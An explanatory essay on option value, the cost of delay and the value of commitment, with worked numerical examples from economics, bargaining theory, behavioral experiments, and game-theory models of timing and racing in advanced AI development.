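# When keeping options open backfires: commitment and the costs of delay

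## What an option is worth and what waiting costs

Option value is what a person, firm or government gains by being able to decide later, after learning more. Economists developed the idea for irreversible choices, which are impossible or very expensive to undo, such as flooding a valley, building a steel mill or letting a species die out. Someone who waits may learn in time that the choice would have been a mistake. Option value is therefore a standard argument for caution, and people now use it in disputes over when to write laws for AI.

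The cost of delay is everything the decision-maker loses by deciding later: benefits that come late or never, harm in the meantime, and options that disappear, sometimes because a rival takes them. Keeping options open can also weaken a bargaining position, since a bargainer who visibly gives up alternatives (what economists call a commitment) may get better terms than one who keeps them. Whether to wait therefore depends on how the value of the option compares with the cost of delay, and a small numerical example is enough to work out what determines each.

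### Where the idea comes from

The concept dates from 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed a development project that would permanently destroy a natural area while the project's consequences were still uncertain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners commonly replace an uncertain benefit with its average and then compare totals. Henry proved that this makes them choose irreversible options more often than they should, even if they are indifferent to risk, and called the result the irreversibility effect. The error arises because the average leaves out planners' ability to respond to what they learn later.

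A handbook chapter from an organisation of mostly wealthy states, the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, reduces the argument to a forest that its owner can keep or clear for farming. The owner knows what crops will bring in but not what the forest is worth, since nobody has yet screened most of its species. Clearing it now settles the matter for good. Keeping it now leaves both choices open in the next period, when the owner will know more. Write EW for the expected value of waiting and then taking the better course, ED for that of developing at once, and EP for that of preserving for ever. Then

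option value = EW − max(ED, EP).

Quasi-option value can exceed zero only when uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn are all present. The chapter uses this name because "option value" in environmental economics often means the gap between what risk-averse people would pay in advance and the benefit they can expect. Quasi-option value does not depend on risk aversion.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied this reasoning to business investment in a 1994 book. A firm that can build a factory holds something like a financial option. Building uses up the option, so the firm should count the option's lost value as part of the factory's cost. In *Sunk Costs and Real Options in Antitrust*, Pindyck (2005) applies this to competition law, arguing that counting only the cost of machines and buildings underestimates the cost of entering a market.

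### One project, four conditions

Suppose an investor is considering an irreversible project that costs 100. It will be worth either 180 or 60, with equal chance. Its average worth is 120, so building now is worth 20. If waiting a year costs nothing and reveals which value is correct, the investor will build only in the good case, gaining 80. The chance of that is one half, so waiting is worth 40. The option value is the difference between waiting and building now, which is 20.

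The extra 20 comes entirely from avoiding the bad case. An investor who acts now loses 40 half of the time, which is an expected loss of 20. If the good case is worth 300 instead of 180, acting is worth 80 and waiting 100, so the gap is still 20. Widening the spread around the same average increases the gap. If the project will prove to be worth either 220 or 20, acting is still worth 20 but waiting is worth 60. Dixit and Pindyck treat the option in the original example as an asset worth 40 that the investor destroys by building. The true cost of building now is then 140, against an average worth of 120, so waiting is still better.

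All this assumes that the wait is free, the news perfect and the chance to build still there next year.

Suppose first that the project would also bring in 30 during its first year, in both the good case and the bad case. An investor who waits forgoes that 30. Acting now is then worth 50 and waiting is still worth 40, so the investor should build now, even though the uncertainty and the loss that waiting would avoid are unchanged.

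If there is no first-year benefit and the news is only 70 per cent reliable, the project is worth 144 on average after good news (seven chances in ten of 180, three of 60), a gain of 44. After bad news it is worth 96, and the investor declines. Good news comes half of the time, so waiting is worth 22, barely more than acting now. Waiting has option value only if the news could change the decision. Below a reliability of two thirds it could not, because even after bad news the project would be worth more than 100 on average and the investor would still build.

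Finally, suppose the news is perfect again, but the chance to build disappears during the year with probability q. Waiting is then worth (1 − q) × 40, which is less than 20 if q exceeds one half. If the news is also unreliable, a smaller risk of losing the chance makes acting now better. With news that is 70 per cent reliable, a risk of just over 9 per cent is enough.

As a general rule, waiting is worthwhile only when the expected loss it avoids exceeds the cost of delay. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, framed this as a rule for investing, which is worthwhile only when deferring costs more than the information from waiting is worth. Waiting can be the better choice even when it means giving up income. In one of Pindyck's examples, a firm can enter a market for a sunk cost of 33.3. It would earn 11.1 in the first period and then either 44.4 or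 nothing, with equal chance, so entering now just breaks even on average. If the firm waits, it gives up the 11.1 but avoids spending 33.3 in the half of cases where the market later earns nothing. That is an expected saving of 16.7, which makes waiting worth 5.6 more than entering now.

There is little evidence on how large option value is in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues (2002), in which option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to price the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. A survey about water quality at Clear Lake, Iowa, by Corrigan and colleagues (2008) suggests that option value can be large. The compensation respondents implicitly wanted for giving up a year of learning was more than 75 per cent of their average willingness to pay.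 However, the survey had only 158 respondents, and its questions were hypothetical.

### Learning that comes only from acting

In the example, the news arrives by itself. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher also assumed that information comes with the passage of time, whether or not anyone develops the land. Hanemann called this independent learning. Oil prices are an example, since a firm can learn next year's price, as Pindyck remarks, by waiting a year and looking in the newspaper.

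With a research programme, however, a firm may discover the cost, and even whether the project is feasible, only by spending money on it. Waiting then yields no information, so the wish to learn is a reason to start early. If a firm can learn from the experience of others working on similar problems, it has a reason to wait, but so do they. Pindyck notes that nobody may invest, in which case each firm is waiting for information that none of them will produce.

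In the running example, suppose waiting reveals nothing, but a trial costing 10 would show whether the project is worth 180 or 60. An investor who runs the trial and then decides can expect 40 − 10 = 30, compared with 20 from building immediately and at most 20 from waiting. Any trial that costs less than 20 is worth running.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models this middle course for firms adopting AI. A firm's surplus from an AI system equals the importance of the task multiplied by the firm's own capability (clean data, trained staff and ways of checking output) and by the quality of the AI models on the market, which will improve by an uncertain amount. The firm has three choices.

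- It can deploy fully. It pays a large sunk cost and earns at once, but the installed system captures only a fraction of later improvements in AI.
- It can wait, see how good the next models are, and deploy only if that is profitable. Meanwhile its own capability does not grow.
- It can run a pilot, which costs little and earns nothing but raises the firm's capability before the same later decision.

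A pilot is better than waiting exactly when it raises the expected, discounted value of that later decision by more than it costs. In Tewari's illustrative example, the pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and full deployment −0.098 when the installed system captures 20 per cent of future progress. If it captures 80 per cent, full deployment is worth 0.358 and becomes the best option. By the model's formula, full deployment overtakes the pilot at about 48 per cent. Faster progress in AI can therefore be a reason to put off full deployment, since it makes next year's purchase more attractive while an inflexible system bought today gains little from it.

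These values are invented for illustration, and Tewari works at a venture firm that invests in AI. Tewari's pilot also differs from the trial in the running example because it adds a known amount of capability and reveals nothing about whether the system will work. Its value lies in preparation. Tewari acknowledges this and notes that a pilot that also produced information would be valuable for both reasons. For a firm unsure whether AI suits its work at all, the model probably understates the case for a small trial.

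### When both courses are irreversible

In climate policy, irreversibility is an argument both for waiting and for acting now. One side says that governments should learn more before they spend money on cutting emissions, because climate science is advancing and the money can't be recovered. But emissions continue while governments learn, and some of the warming and damage will be permanent. The OECD chapter identifies both irreversibilities and concludes that any analysis of waiting has to include the damage done in the meantime.

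The running example can carry this too. Let the project be a programme of emission cuts that costs 100 and proves to be worth 180 if warming is severe and 60 if it is mild. Waiting still saves 40 in the mild case. Now add a lasting harm, X, which a period of uncontrolled emissions causes in the severe case and which no later policy can repair. Waiting is then worth 40 − X/2, and it loses to acting once X exceeds 40. With a probability p of severe warming, waiting is better only if

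(1 − p) × 40 > p × X.

The left side is the capital that early policy wastes if warming turns out mild, and the right side is the permanent damage that delay does if warming turns out severe. If the chance of severe warming is two thirds, a lasting harm of 20 is enough to justify acting. At even odds, the threshold would also fall to 20 if the government could recover half of its loss in the mild case by selling equipment or putting it to other uses. Whether to act early therefore depends on the odds, on how much of the capital can't be recovered, and on how far deeper cuts later can make up for emissions now.

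General theory does not establish which of the two effects is larger. The 1974 results cover only all-or-nothing choices, or benefits that rise in strict proportion to the investment, whereas a government can cut emissions by a little or a lot. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the preference for flexibility holds more widely than economists had recognised, provided that information becomes more valuable as the decision-maker becomes more flexible. The preference fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another. Even where it holds, a government must still work out which policy is more flexible. It can relax emission limits that turn out to be too strict, though it cannot recover the money already spent, and it cannot bring back a lost ecosystem. Nobody has firm probabilities to put into the formula, which makes better information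 more valuable but does not reduce the losses from waiting for it.

### The price of waiting for superintelligence

The benefits lost by waiting are largest in the debate over superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. "Astronomical Waste", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper on the opportunity cost of delaying technology, counts everyone who might ever live. On that view, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes human extinction less likely. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) counts only people who are alive today and reaches nearly the opposite result.

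The simplest model in the 2026 paper compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average living person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine permanently cuts everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. If the probability of failure is x, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x must be below 97 per cent. This limit depends mostly on the assumption about medicine. If success added only 20 years to a life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

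Nobody has to choose between now and never, so Bostrom goes on to ask how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. The model turns the 40 years of remaining life into a constant risk of death of one in forty a year, which everyone runs for as long as the launch is delayed. (The present toll, some 170,000 deaths a day, is lower: under 1 per cent of the world's population a year.) The best moment to launch comes when the probability of failure has fallen to

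(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a success (1/1,400) and r the rate at which the risk declines. If safety work removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, the threshold is about 19 per cent. If it removes half, the threshold is about 3 per cent, because waiting then buys so much more. The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the web forum LessWrong lists the resulting delays, of which these are a selection:

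| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In Bostrom's model, an early launch is better when safety research is slow, even at a risk of 50 per cent, because waiting avoids little loss. The model's longest delays occur when the risk is high and falls slowly but steadily.

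The best delay is sensitive to the inputs. If the initial risk is 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, launching immediately is best, but discounting future years of life at 3 per cent changes the best delay to 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the best delay drops back to zero. Bostrom also estimates that if people could count on a 90 per cent drop in age-related decline within five years without superintelligence, a delay of 50 years would carry a smaller risk of death than a delay of ten years does now.

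In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest once researchers can study the finished system directly. The best plan is then often to develop the capability quickly and pause before using it. At an initial risk of 20 per cent, the best pause ranges from zero to 1.3 years across eight scenarios. Bostrom also adds safety tests, which introduce option value in the strict sense because the decision-maker can now respond to the results. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raises the risk.

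The result depends almost entirely on whose interests are counted. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the calculation leaves out future generations and the preferences of living people, many of whom care about what happens after their death. Häggström expects that most people would reject even a 1 per cent risk of extinction in exchange for living to 1,000. Häggström would also require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone took the gamble, a requirement Bostrom's paper does not discuss. In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic added that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked human extinction for a slim chance of immortality.

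Bostrom replied there that the view from existing people's interests is one component of a fuller ethics, and not the position Bostrom would endorse all things considered. Bostrom also argued that governments in practice come closer to serving present citizens than to serving all possible future people. That is probably true, but it does not justify the high thresholds, because caring less about the future is very different from being indifferent to extinction. The simplest model can be extended to include concern for humanity's survival. If each living person values that survival as much as F more years of their own life, and humanity would survive without superintelligence, then launching is worthwhile only if the risk is below 1,360 / (1,400 + F). This threshold is the original 97 per cent when F is zero, 49 per cent when F is 1,400, and 10 per cent when F is 12,200.

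Counting future people also weakens the case against delay. Ordinary deaths do not end the species, so the only hazard that accumulates during a wait is the risk of some other catastrophe. Bostrom cites a model of this kind by Binder (2021), in which the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals that background risk. Bostrom leaves his own calculation from this wider perspective to future work.

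## When fewer options are better: commitment and indecision

In the running example, an extra option that costs nothing can't hurt the investor, because the investor can ignore it if it is worse than the others, and nobody else behaves differently because the investor might still build. In a negotiation, however, the other side also knows which options are available and can respond to them. A seller who knows that the buyer could pay more has a reason to hold out for a higher price, so the buyer might do better if paying more were impossible.

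The economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), deals with bargains in which many different terms would suit both sides better than no agreement. Each side would concede rather than lose the deal, and each knows this about the other, so the facts alone do not determine the price. Schelling argued that a bargainer can settle it by removing their own ability to back down.

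Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller would accept $16,000 if no one offered more. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the buyer pays more than $16,000 for the house. Even a price of $16,001 would now cost the buyer $21,001 in total, which is more than the house is worth to the buyer. A seller who knows about the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

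Schelling explained the effect with the "last clear chance" doctrine from accident law, which covers cases where one party can still prevent an accident after the other no longer can. A commitment leaves that last chance with the opponent. If one driver speeds up until stopping is impossible, and the other driver sees it, the other has to yield. Union leaders do something similar when they persuade their members that only incompetent negotiators would settle for less than $2. The leaders then cannot accept $1.60 without losing their posts, and the employer knows it. Schelling, who spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations before writing the essay, admitted that an observer can seldom tell whether such a tactic is deliberate.

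### A bargaining game

A small game illustrates what a commitment can be worth. Two players, A and B, each choose either to demand the larger share or to yield. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B yields | B demands |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| A demands | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Demanding is better against an opponent who yields (3 instead of 2), and yielding is better against one who demands (1 instead of 0). The game therefore has two equilibria in which one player demands and the other yields, meaning that neither can do better by changing only their own choice. The payoffs don't determine which player demands. In a third equilibrium, both choose at random. If B demands with probability p, A can expect 2 − p from yielding and 3(1 − p) from demanding. These are equal when p is one half. Each player can then expect 1.5, and a quarter of the time both demand and get nothing.

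Now suppose A gives up the ability to yield, and B sees this before choosing. B gets 1 by yielding and 0 by not yielding, so B yields and A gets 3. The commitment value is 1.5 compared with the random equilibrium, even though A only discarded an option.

B may be binding itself at the same moment. If binding ends in a collision with probability q, it is worth 3(1 − q), which beats 1.5 only when q is below one half. (If B's chance of binding is the same whatever A does, the limit is 0.6, because a player who stays free may meet a bound opponent and get only 1.) When both can bind and neither can see in time what the other has done, each binds with probability 0.6 in the symmetric equilibrium and can expect only 1.2, so both would be better off if neither could bind.

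Custom can achieve the same result without the collisions. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, describes two people who can each claim or leave an asset worth 99, where a fight costs each of them 1. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each claims the asset 99 per cent of the time and gains nothing on average. If both expect one of them to claim and the other to defer, neither has a reason to do anything else. Myerson models ownership as an expectation of this kind.

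### What makes a commitment work

A commitment works only if the opponent sees it, believes it and has not already made their own. In Schelling's account, giving up flexibility is a pure loss when the other side does not notice or understand it. Timing matters just as much, because two people bargaining by post may each sign a binding offer, incompatible with the other's, before either letter arrives. The advantage then goes to whoever is known to be out of reach, because a commitment cannot deter someone who won't hear of it.

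Making the opponent believe the commitment is harder. The seller can undermine the house buyer's bet by offering the third party a small sum to cancel it. The third party will collect nothing if the sale goes through at $16,000, and so has good reason to accept. Bets with many people would be harder to undo. A negotiator can also stake their reputation on a position, but this works only if both the opening position and the final terms are public. Any loophole that the opponent can see also weakens the commitment.

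The main danger is committing to more than the other side can concede. A buyer who is bound to pay no more than $16,000 loses the house if the seller cannot go below $17,000. Someone who knows little about the opponent's limits therefore has more to lose by binding early, so option value favours waiting even though commitment value favours acting first. Once two sides have committed to incompatible positions, both want a way out, but they may fail to agree on one because each way out favours one side.

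Schelling applied the same analysis to promises. The legal "right" to be sued helps a company because nobody would lend to it otherwise. Promises that no court will enforce, including many that AI companies make about safety, need some other support, and one method is to divide them into smaller steps. Two donors who each agree to give a million dollars if the other does may both be tempted to cheat, but if they alternate small payments, neither risks more than one instalment.

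### Burning bridges

An army that burns the bridge behind it is a standard example of commitment. Pecorino (2018), in *Bridge Burning and Escape Routes*, worked out when this raises the army's expected payoff. In the model, two rivals spend effort on a contest. If the contest is otherwise even, a side that spends X against its rival's Y has odds of (X/Y)^r to 1 of winning. The exponent r measures how strongly effort affects the odds. Doubling one's effort doubles the odds if r is 1 and quadruples them if r is 2. Burning the bridge increases the army's loss if it is defeated, which gives it a reason to fight harder.

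If two sides compete for a prize worth 100, with r at 1.5 and no loss for the loser, Pecorino's formulas give each side an expected net gain of 12.5 after subtracting its effort. If one side adds a loss of 30 in case of defeat, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 60 per cent, but its expected gain falls to 0.7 because it puts in more effort and loses 30 if defeated. If it adds a loss of 60, the rival can no longer gain by fighting and gives up, so the first side collects the full 100.

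Pecorino proves that the pattern holds generally for values of r below 2. If both sides keep fighting, burning a bridge always lowers the expected payoff of the side that burns it. It helps that side only by making the rival concede, which requires r to be above 1 and the self-imposed loss to be large enough. A commitment too weak to make the rival concede is worse than no commitment. Leaving the rival an escape route, for example by offering a dictator asylum, raises both sides' expected payoffs whenever both would otherwise fight. These results apply to a single contest. If the two armies will meet again, heavy losses for one strengthen the other, which gives the other more reason to fight now.

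### Paying to keep doors open

Even without an opponent, the case for a free extra option assumes that people ignore options they do not need. Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, tested this with a computer game. Players had 100 clicks. Clicking on one of three doors opened a room, and each click inside it paid a random amount. The average was 3 cents in every room, though the players did not know this. Changing rooms used up a click and paid nothing. For some of the 157 players, the doors stayed open throughout. For the others, a door shrank with every click they spent elsewhere and vanished after 15 such clicks unless they clicked on it first. Players with shrinking doors changed rooms 16.7 times on average, compared with 7.5 for the rest, and missed out on 14 per cent of their possible earnings, compared with 8 per cent.

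In a second experiment, with 105 players, shrinking doors increased switching even among those who had learned beforehand that the rooms paid the same on average, so ignorance of the payoffs does not explain the difference. The effect also persisted when each switch cost money. In the last experiment, with 91 players, some could reopen a vanished door at no extra charge, so they had no practical reason to keep it from closing. They switched 10.4 times, compared with 6.1 for players whose doors never closed and 12.8 for players who lost doors for good. Shin and Ariely concluded that people's dislike of watching an option disappear matters more than any wish for flexibility.

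Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014) replicated the behaviour in *Foraging for Alternatives*. They presented the rooms as casinos to 63 students, and the threat of closure raised the number of switches from 5.5 to 8.9. They also report a nine-option variant from *When to Walk Away* (Ejova, Navarro and Perfors, 2009), in which people let options go more readily when the differences between them were easier to see.

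Neth and colleagues dispute that the habit is irrational. Many options get worse with use, as a patch of food does for a foraging animal, so it makes sense to keep others available. They told the students that slot machines in one casino paid less the longer one played, and that machines in another paid more. The payouts did not actually change this way, but students switched most where they expected a decline, and the threat of closure had its largest effect there. This is a good defence of the habit in general, since few real options are guaranteed not to get worse, but it does not justify paying to keep a door from closing when players could reopen it for nothing.

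### Choices one can take back

The option to reverse a decision can also do harm after it is made. In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) gave students a photography course in which each made two prints and had to give one away. Some could swap the prints within a few days, while for others the choice was final. Over the following days, liking for the chosen print grew more among students who could not swap. Other students, asked to predict their feelings, expected no difference. Only 25 people in this comparison lived with a real choice.

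The students in the course knew before choosing whether they could swap, so those who couldn't may have chosen more carefully. Gilbert and Ebert therefore ran a second study, in which people picked one of two art posters and only then learned whether they could exchange it. Fifteen minutes later, people who could not exchange their poster placed it 0.7 of a place higher on average in their ranking of nine, while those who could exchange theirs had not moved it on average. This group was also small, with 29 people, and the result only just reached statistical significance. When the researchers described the study to other people, most said they would want to be able to exchange their poster.

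Gilbert and Ebert's explanation is that people make the best of choices they cannot change but keep looking for faults in those they can. *Reversible decisions* (2013) reported three later studies of the mental processes behind the effect. The practical lesson is limited, because being slightly happier with a poster does not justify giving up the right to return a faulty car.

The claim that people suffer from having too many options is better known and has held up less well. In an experiment that Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000, a grocery stall offered shoppers either 24 jams or 6. The larger display attracted more people, but only 3 per cent of those who stopped bought jam, compared with 30 per cent at the smaller one. Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined 50 experiments in a 2010 meta-analysis and found an average effect of virtually zero, with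 wide variation between studies. Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman looked for the source of that variation in a 2015 meta-analysis and found that large assortments do harm when the options are hard to compare, when the task is difficult, or when people do not know what they want.

### Projects that nobody stops

Firms have a related problem with projects they start in order to learn. In *What Is Not a Real Option* (2004), the management scholars Adner and Levinthal argued that the value of such a project depends on the firm's willingness to abandon it, and that firms often fail to abandon these projects. In the running example, waiting was worth 20 more than building at once because the investor would decline to build in the bad case. If the investor would build anyway in that case with probability s, the gain shrinks to 20(1 − s). A trial that costs 10 is then worth 30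 − 20s, compared with 20 for building at once, so the investor would do better to skip the trial if s exceeds one half.

An exploratory project usually lacks the market price and expiry date of a financial option, and Adner and Levinthal point out that nobody can prove it has failed. If it misses a target, more money, more time or a different market might still have brought success. Its managers have careers at stake and may not know what else the firm could do with the money. Managers at one firm spoke of a "death row" of projects that kept surviving after the firm had marked them for closure.

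Adner and Levinthal's remedy is to fix deadlines, target markets and technical goals at the start. They acknowledge that this means a firm will sometimes close a project in which it missed the original goal but discovered something better.

McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow, in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, replied that abandonment is only one form of flexibility, since a firm can also expand, shrink or redirect a project. Criteria set at the start reflect what the firm knew then, and the purpose of the project was to learn more. They attributed runaway projects to bad management. In one of their examples, a team planned a large, irreversible investment in wireless services for public places, then redesigned the project with McGrath's help around small markets where customers would pay for the technology as it was. The firm later closed the separate venture and folded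 the work into an existing business, which was easier because it had spent little.

The two sides are closer than they sound, because McGrath and colleagues also recommend milestones, staged spending and regular review. They disagree about whether the people running a project should be allowed to revise the conditions for stopping it. Learning is a good reason to allow this, but managers of a failing project would also use it as an excuse. Giving that authority to someone outside the project would partly answer both objections. The evidence on how firms behave is thin. Both articles cite Jeffrey Reuer and Michael Leiblein (2000), who found that international investments did not limit firms' losses in the way option theory predicts.

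A later simulation adds to Adner and Levinthal's doubts. In *Toward a behavioral theory of real options*, Posen, Leiblein and Chen (2018) modelled firms that are unsure of even a project's current value and learn about it with some bias. Greater uncertainty normally raises an option's value, but in this model it can lower it, so that a firm does better by committing to one course.

### A minimum, with freedom above it

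People who distrust their own later choices can bind themselves, a problem Schelling spent much of his later career on. But a person who fixes everything in advance loses the option of responding to events. In their 2006 paper "Commitment vs. Flexibility", Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos asked which options a saver facing this trade-off should remove. The saver doesn't know how pressing next year's needs will be, which is a reason to keep options open, but also expects to be tempted to overspend. They proved that the best rule always includes a minimum amount of saving, and gave the conditions under which that minimum is the only restriction needed.

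Suppose a saver has 100 and would like to spend 25 in an ordinary year and 50 in a difficult one, but knows that temptation will raise these amounts to 33 and 60. A rule that requires saving at least 50 changes nothing in an ordinary year and reduces spending in a difficult year to 50. The rule does no harm, because the saver foresees no need that would justify spending more. Fixing spending in advance at, say, 40 would also remove the effect of temptation, but 40 is too much in an ordinary year and too little in a difficult one. If both kinds of year are equally likely and satisfaction grows with the logarithm of what the saver spends and keeps, the minimum-saving rule is better than either complete freedom or any fixed amount.

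With only two possible levels of need, a stricter rule would be even better. A saver allowed to spend only 25 or 50 would choose 25 in an ordinary year, even when tempted, because spending 50 would leave too little for later. When needs can take any value within a range, then under fairly mild conditions gaps between the permitted amounts no longer help, and the minimum alone is best. Amador, Werning and Angeletos suggest applying the same analysis to fiscal constitutions, where voters want a government to be able to spend more in a crisis but cannot easily check whether there is one.

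## When a rival can act first: the race to build advanced AI

In the running example, the chance to build had a fixed probability q of disappearing while the investor waited. If a rival wants the same project, q depends on what the rival does, and the rival is also deciding whether to build now or wait. Economists use the term "preemption" for acting early so that a rival cannot act first.

Suppose two investors want the project and only one can have it. If both try to build at the same time, a coin toss decides, and the loser pays nothing. If both wait for the news, each has an even chance of getting the project in the good case, so waiting is worth 20 to each instead of 40. An investor who builds while the other waits also gets 20. But one who waits while the other builds gets nothing, compared with an expected 10 from trying to build too. Building now is therefore never worse than waiting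 and sometimes better. So both investors try to build, and each can expect 10, although each could have expected 20 if both had waited.

Greater uncertainty can make waiting attractive again. If the project turns out to be worth either 220 or 20, waiting is worth 30 to each investor if both wait, while building first as the other waits is still worth only 20. Each then prefers to wait if the other does, though they may still rush to build. Helen Weeds reached a similar result in a 2002 model of competition in research, and compared the rivals to marathon runners who pace each other and put off the sprint.

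### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter

These investors risk only their own money. But a country or company that deploys unsafe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people do, could bring disaster on everyone, including the rivals it beat. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a very large danger would not make both sides wait.

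Tan compares the payoff of a leader, who deploys, with that of a follower, who has let the leader go first. Let V be the value of an AGI that works as its developers intend, π the probability that it does, D the loss each side suffers if it does not, I the cost of deployment and S the follower's share of the prize. Then

leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. As long as S is below one half, leading is better whenever

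V > I / ((1 − 2S)π),

and D does not appear.

Tan expects S, the follower's payoff if the AI is safe, to be close to zero, because the winner could dominate the loser in every field. If S is 0, deployment costs 8, the prize is 30, the chance of safety is 80 per cent and D, the loss from a catastrophe, is 100, the leader can expect −4 and the follower −20. If D is 1,000, they can expect −184 and −200. Leading is better by 16 in both cases, and it stays better for any prize above 10. A player with no rival would deploy only for a prize above 35 when D is 100, or above 260 when D is 1,000. Tan calls the range between 10 and the threshold for a player with no rival the "suicide region", and it widens as D increases.

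In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a country that holds back survives as long as its threat of retaliation deters the other side. The payoff from waiting is then about zero, so D stays in the comparison between striking first and waiting, and a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

Fear of disaster can even speed up the race to build AGI. If a player believes its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 but its rival's with probability only 0.7, the advantage of leading rises from 16 to 26 when D is 100, and to 116 when D is 1,000. By the same formula, a player who thought its rival was more careful would let the rival go first if D were large enough.

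The result depends on Tan's assumption that the follower gets almost nothing if all goes well and suffers the full disaster if it does not. In the model, waiting makes AGI safer because π rises with the time spent on safety research. But Tan compares leader and follower at a single moment, when the rival will deploy with the same π if the player holds back. A player who waits alone therefore gains no safety.

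This leaves out the case in which nobody deploys. If both players get zero in that case, each does better than the leader's −4, and a player who trusted the other to hold back would have no reason to deploy. If both waited until π reached 0.95, leading would be worth 15.5 with D at 100. The cost of catastrophe cancels out only for a player who is sure that the rival won't wait. Tan defends the omission by assuming that the race has already begun, and contrasts this model with a 2025 RAND study by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, in which players choose beforehand whether to cooperate. In that study, mutual restraint becomes stable once the cost of disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first.

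Tan proposes changing the payoffs. In the example, a planner who counted both sides' losses would require a prize of at least 60. A regulator could get the leader to use the same threshold by making it liable for an extra 200 (twice D), or by guaranteeing the follower about 42 per cent of the prize. Tan concedes that nobody could post collateral worth twice the loss from global ruin, though a smaller deposit would still raise the threshold.

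### When a rival responds

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, also study two firms that share the risk of a disaster, but in their model greater danger makes firms stop sooner. Each firm advances at a constant speed until it stops for good. Every advance of the frontier risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

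If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point where the risk outweighs what a firm would gain by advancing after its rival has stopped. Beyond that point, each firm would stop if the other did. Both know this, so either can end the race by stopping. Each firm's choice therefore affects the probability of disaster, so D no longer cancels.

Slow detection weakens this. In one of their examples, if the rates are annual, firms discount the future at 10 per cent a year and a continuing race brings disaster after a year on average. Racing forever is then an equilibrium if a firm takes more than 15 years on average to notice that its rival has stopped. If disaster took 20 months on average, the limit would be 7 years. The limits are this long because a safe stop by both firms is worth 8.5 times as much as racing on in the first case and 4.5 times as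 much in the second.

Distrust is a bigger obstacle. Each firm may suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever the danger. If the firms trust each other too little, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If they trust each other somewhat more, stopping at once and racing until disaster are both equilibria. If trust is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever.

Faster detection can make matters worse before it makes them better. Suppose each firm in the example sees an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational. If news of a stop takes more than about 28 months on average to reach the rival, the firms can still agree to stop together. If it takes between 7 and 28 months, each firm would rather keep going until it sees the other stop, so neither stops. If it takes less than about 7 months, a firm can stop first without losing too much, because a rational rival will soon follow.

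In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm can pause and restart. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and the danger depends on how far the most capable AI is ahead of that research. A pause therefore lets safety research catch up, although AI that is already too advanced remains dangerous in the meantime. The paper compares two strategies, always racing and pacing. Under pacing, the leader may pause while a follower catches up, and firms that are level advance at the speed of safety research.

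The outcome depends on two thresholds. Suppose a firm's profits rise by 2 for each unit of its own progress and fall by 1 for each unit of its rival's, while safety advances at half the top speed of AI. Racing then adds 0.5 per unit of time to each firm's profits if both race, and 1 if a firm races alone.

- If the risk is below 0.5, the extra growth is worth the danger even when both race, and firms cannot sustain pacing.
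- Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so each firm does what it expects of the other.
- Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. A firm in the lead would gain by slowing for a while even against a rival that never slows, because the leader alone determines how far AI is ahead of safety.

Faster safety research helps too. At a constant risk of 0.9, racing and pacing are both possible equilibria if safety advances at half of top speed. At 60 per cent, pacing is the only equilibrium of the two, though strategies that weren't compared may produce others. Even under the pacing strategy, the leader still races if AI is already far ahead of safety, because catching up would take too long, so the reassuring result applies to firms that start close to what safety research can handle.

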